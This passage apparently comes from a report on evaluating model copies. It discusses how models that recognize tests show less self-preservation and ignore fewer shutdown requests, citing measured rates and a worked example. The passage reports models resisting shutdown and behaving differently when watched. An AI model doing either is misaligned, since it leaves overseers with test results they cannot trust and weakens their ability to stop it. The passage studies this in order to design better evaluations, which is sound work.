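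Recognizing a test can also affect two derivatives of the same model differently. When Migliarini and colleagues added the sentence "This is an evaluation" to their scenarios, the self-preservation rate of Qwen3-30B-Thinking fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while that of Qwen3-30B-Instruct barely changed. The drop is only suggestive because the Thinking model's results vary so much between runs. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, they lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9% by strengthening the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, but weakening those signals left it at 56.2%. Apparently, this model shows less self-preservation when it recognizes a test, but it seldom recognized the original scenarios as one.

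A model can seem more obedient than its copy in shutdown tests only because it recognizes the tests more often. Suppose both models always stop when they recognize a test and ignore 10% of stop requests otherwise. If the original recognizes 80% of the tests and its smaller copy 40%, the original would appear to fail 2% of the time and the copy 6%, although both would fail at the same rate in real use. Conversely, a copy that fails more often in real use could match its original in testing if it were better at recognizing tests.

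More realistic tests should reduce the problem. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was 0.79 for SWE-chat, 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. Transcripts of real use in a separate collection averaged 0.81, so SWE-chat's altered developer sessions looked about as real. The stop request itself was a strong clue, since the same sessions averaged only 0.43 before it appeared. Requests that came later in a session looked more natural than early ones.

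These scores come from outside judges, and the model under test may respond to different cues. An evaluator comparing a copy with its original should therefore estimate test recognition separately for each, for example by checking whether their failure rates diverge as the tests become more realistic. If the two models agree on obvious tests but differ on realistic ones, the realistic tests are the better guide to their behavior in real use. Gunter and colleagues' stability theorem supports this, since its guarantee weakens as test inputs and real inputs become less similar.
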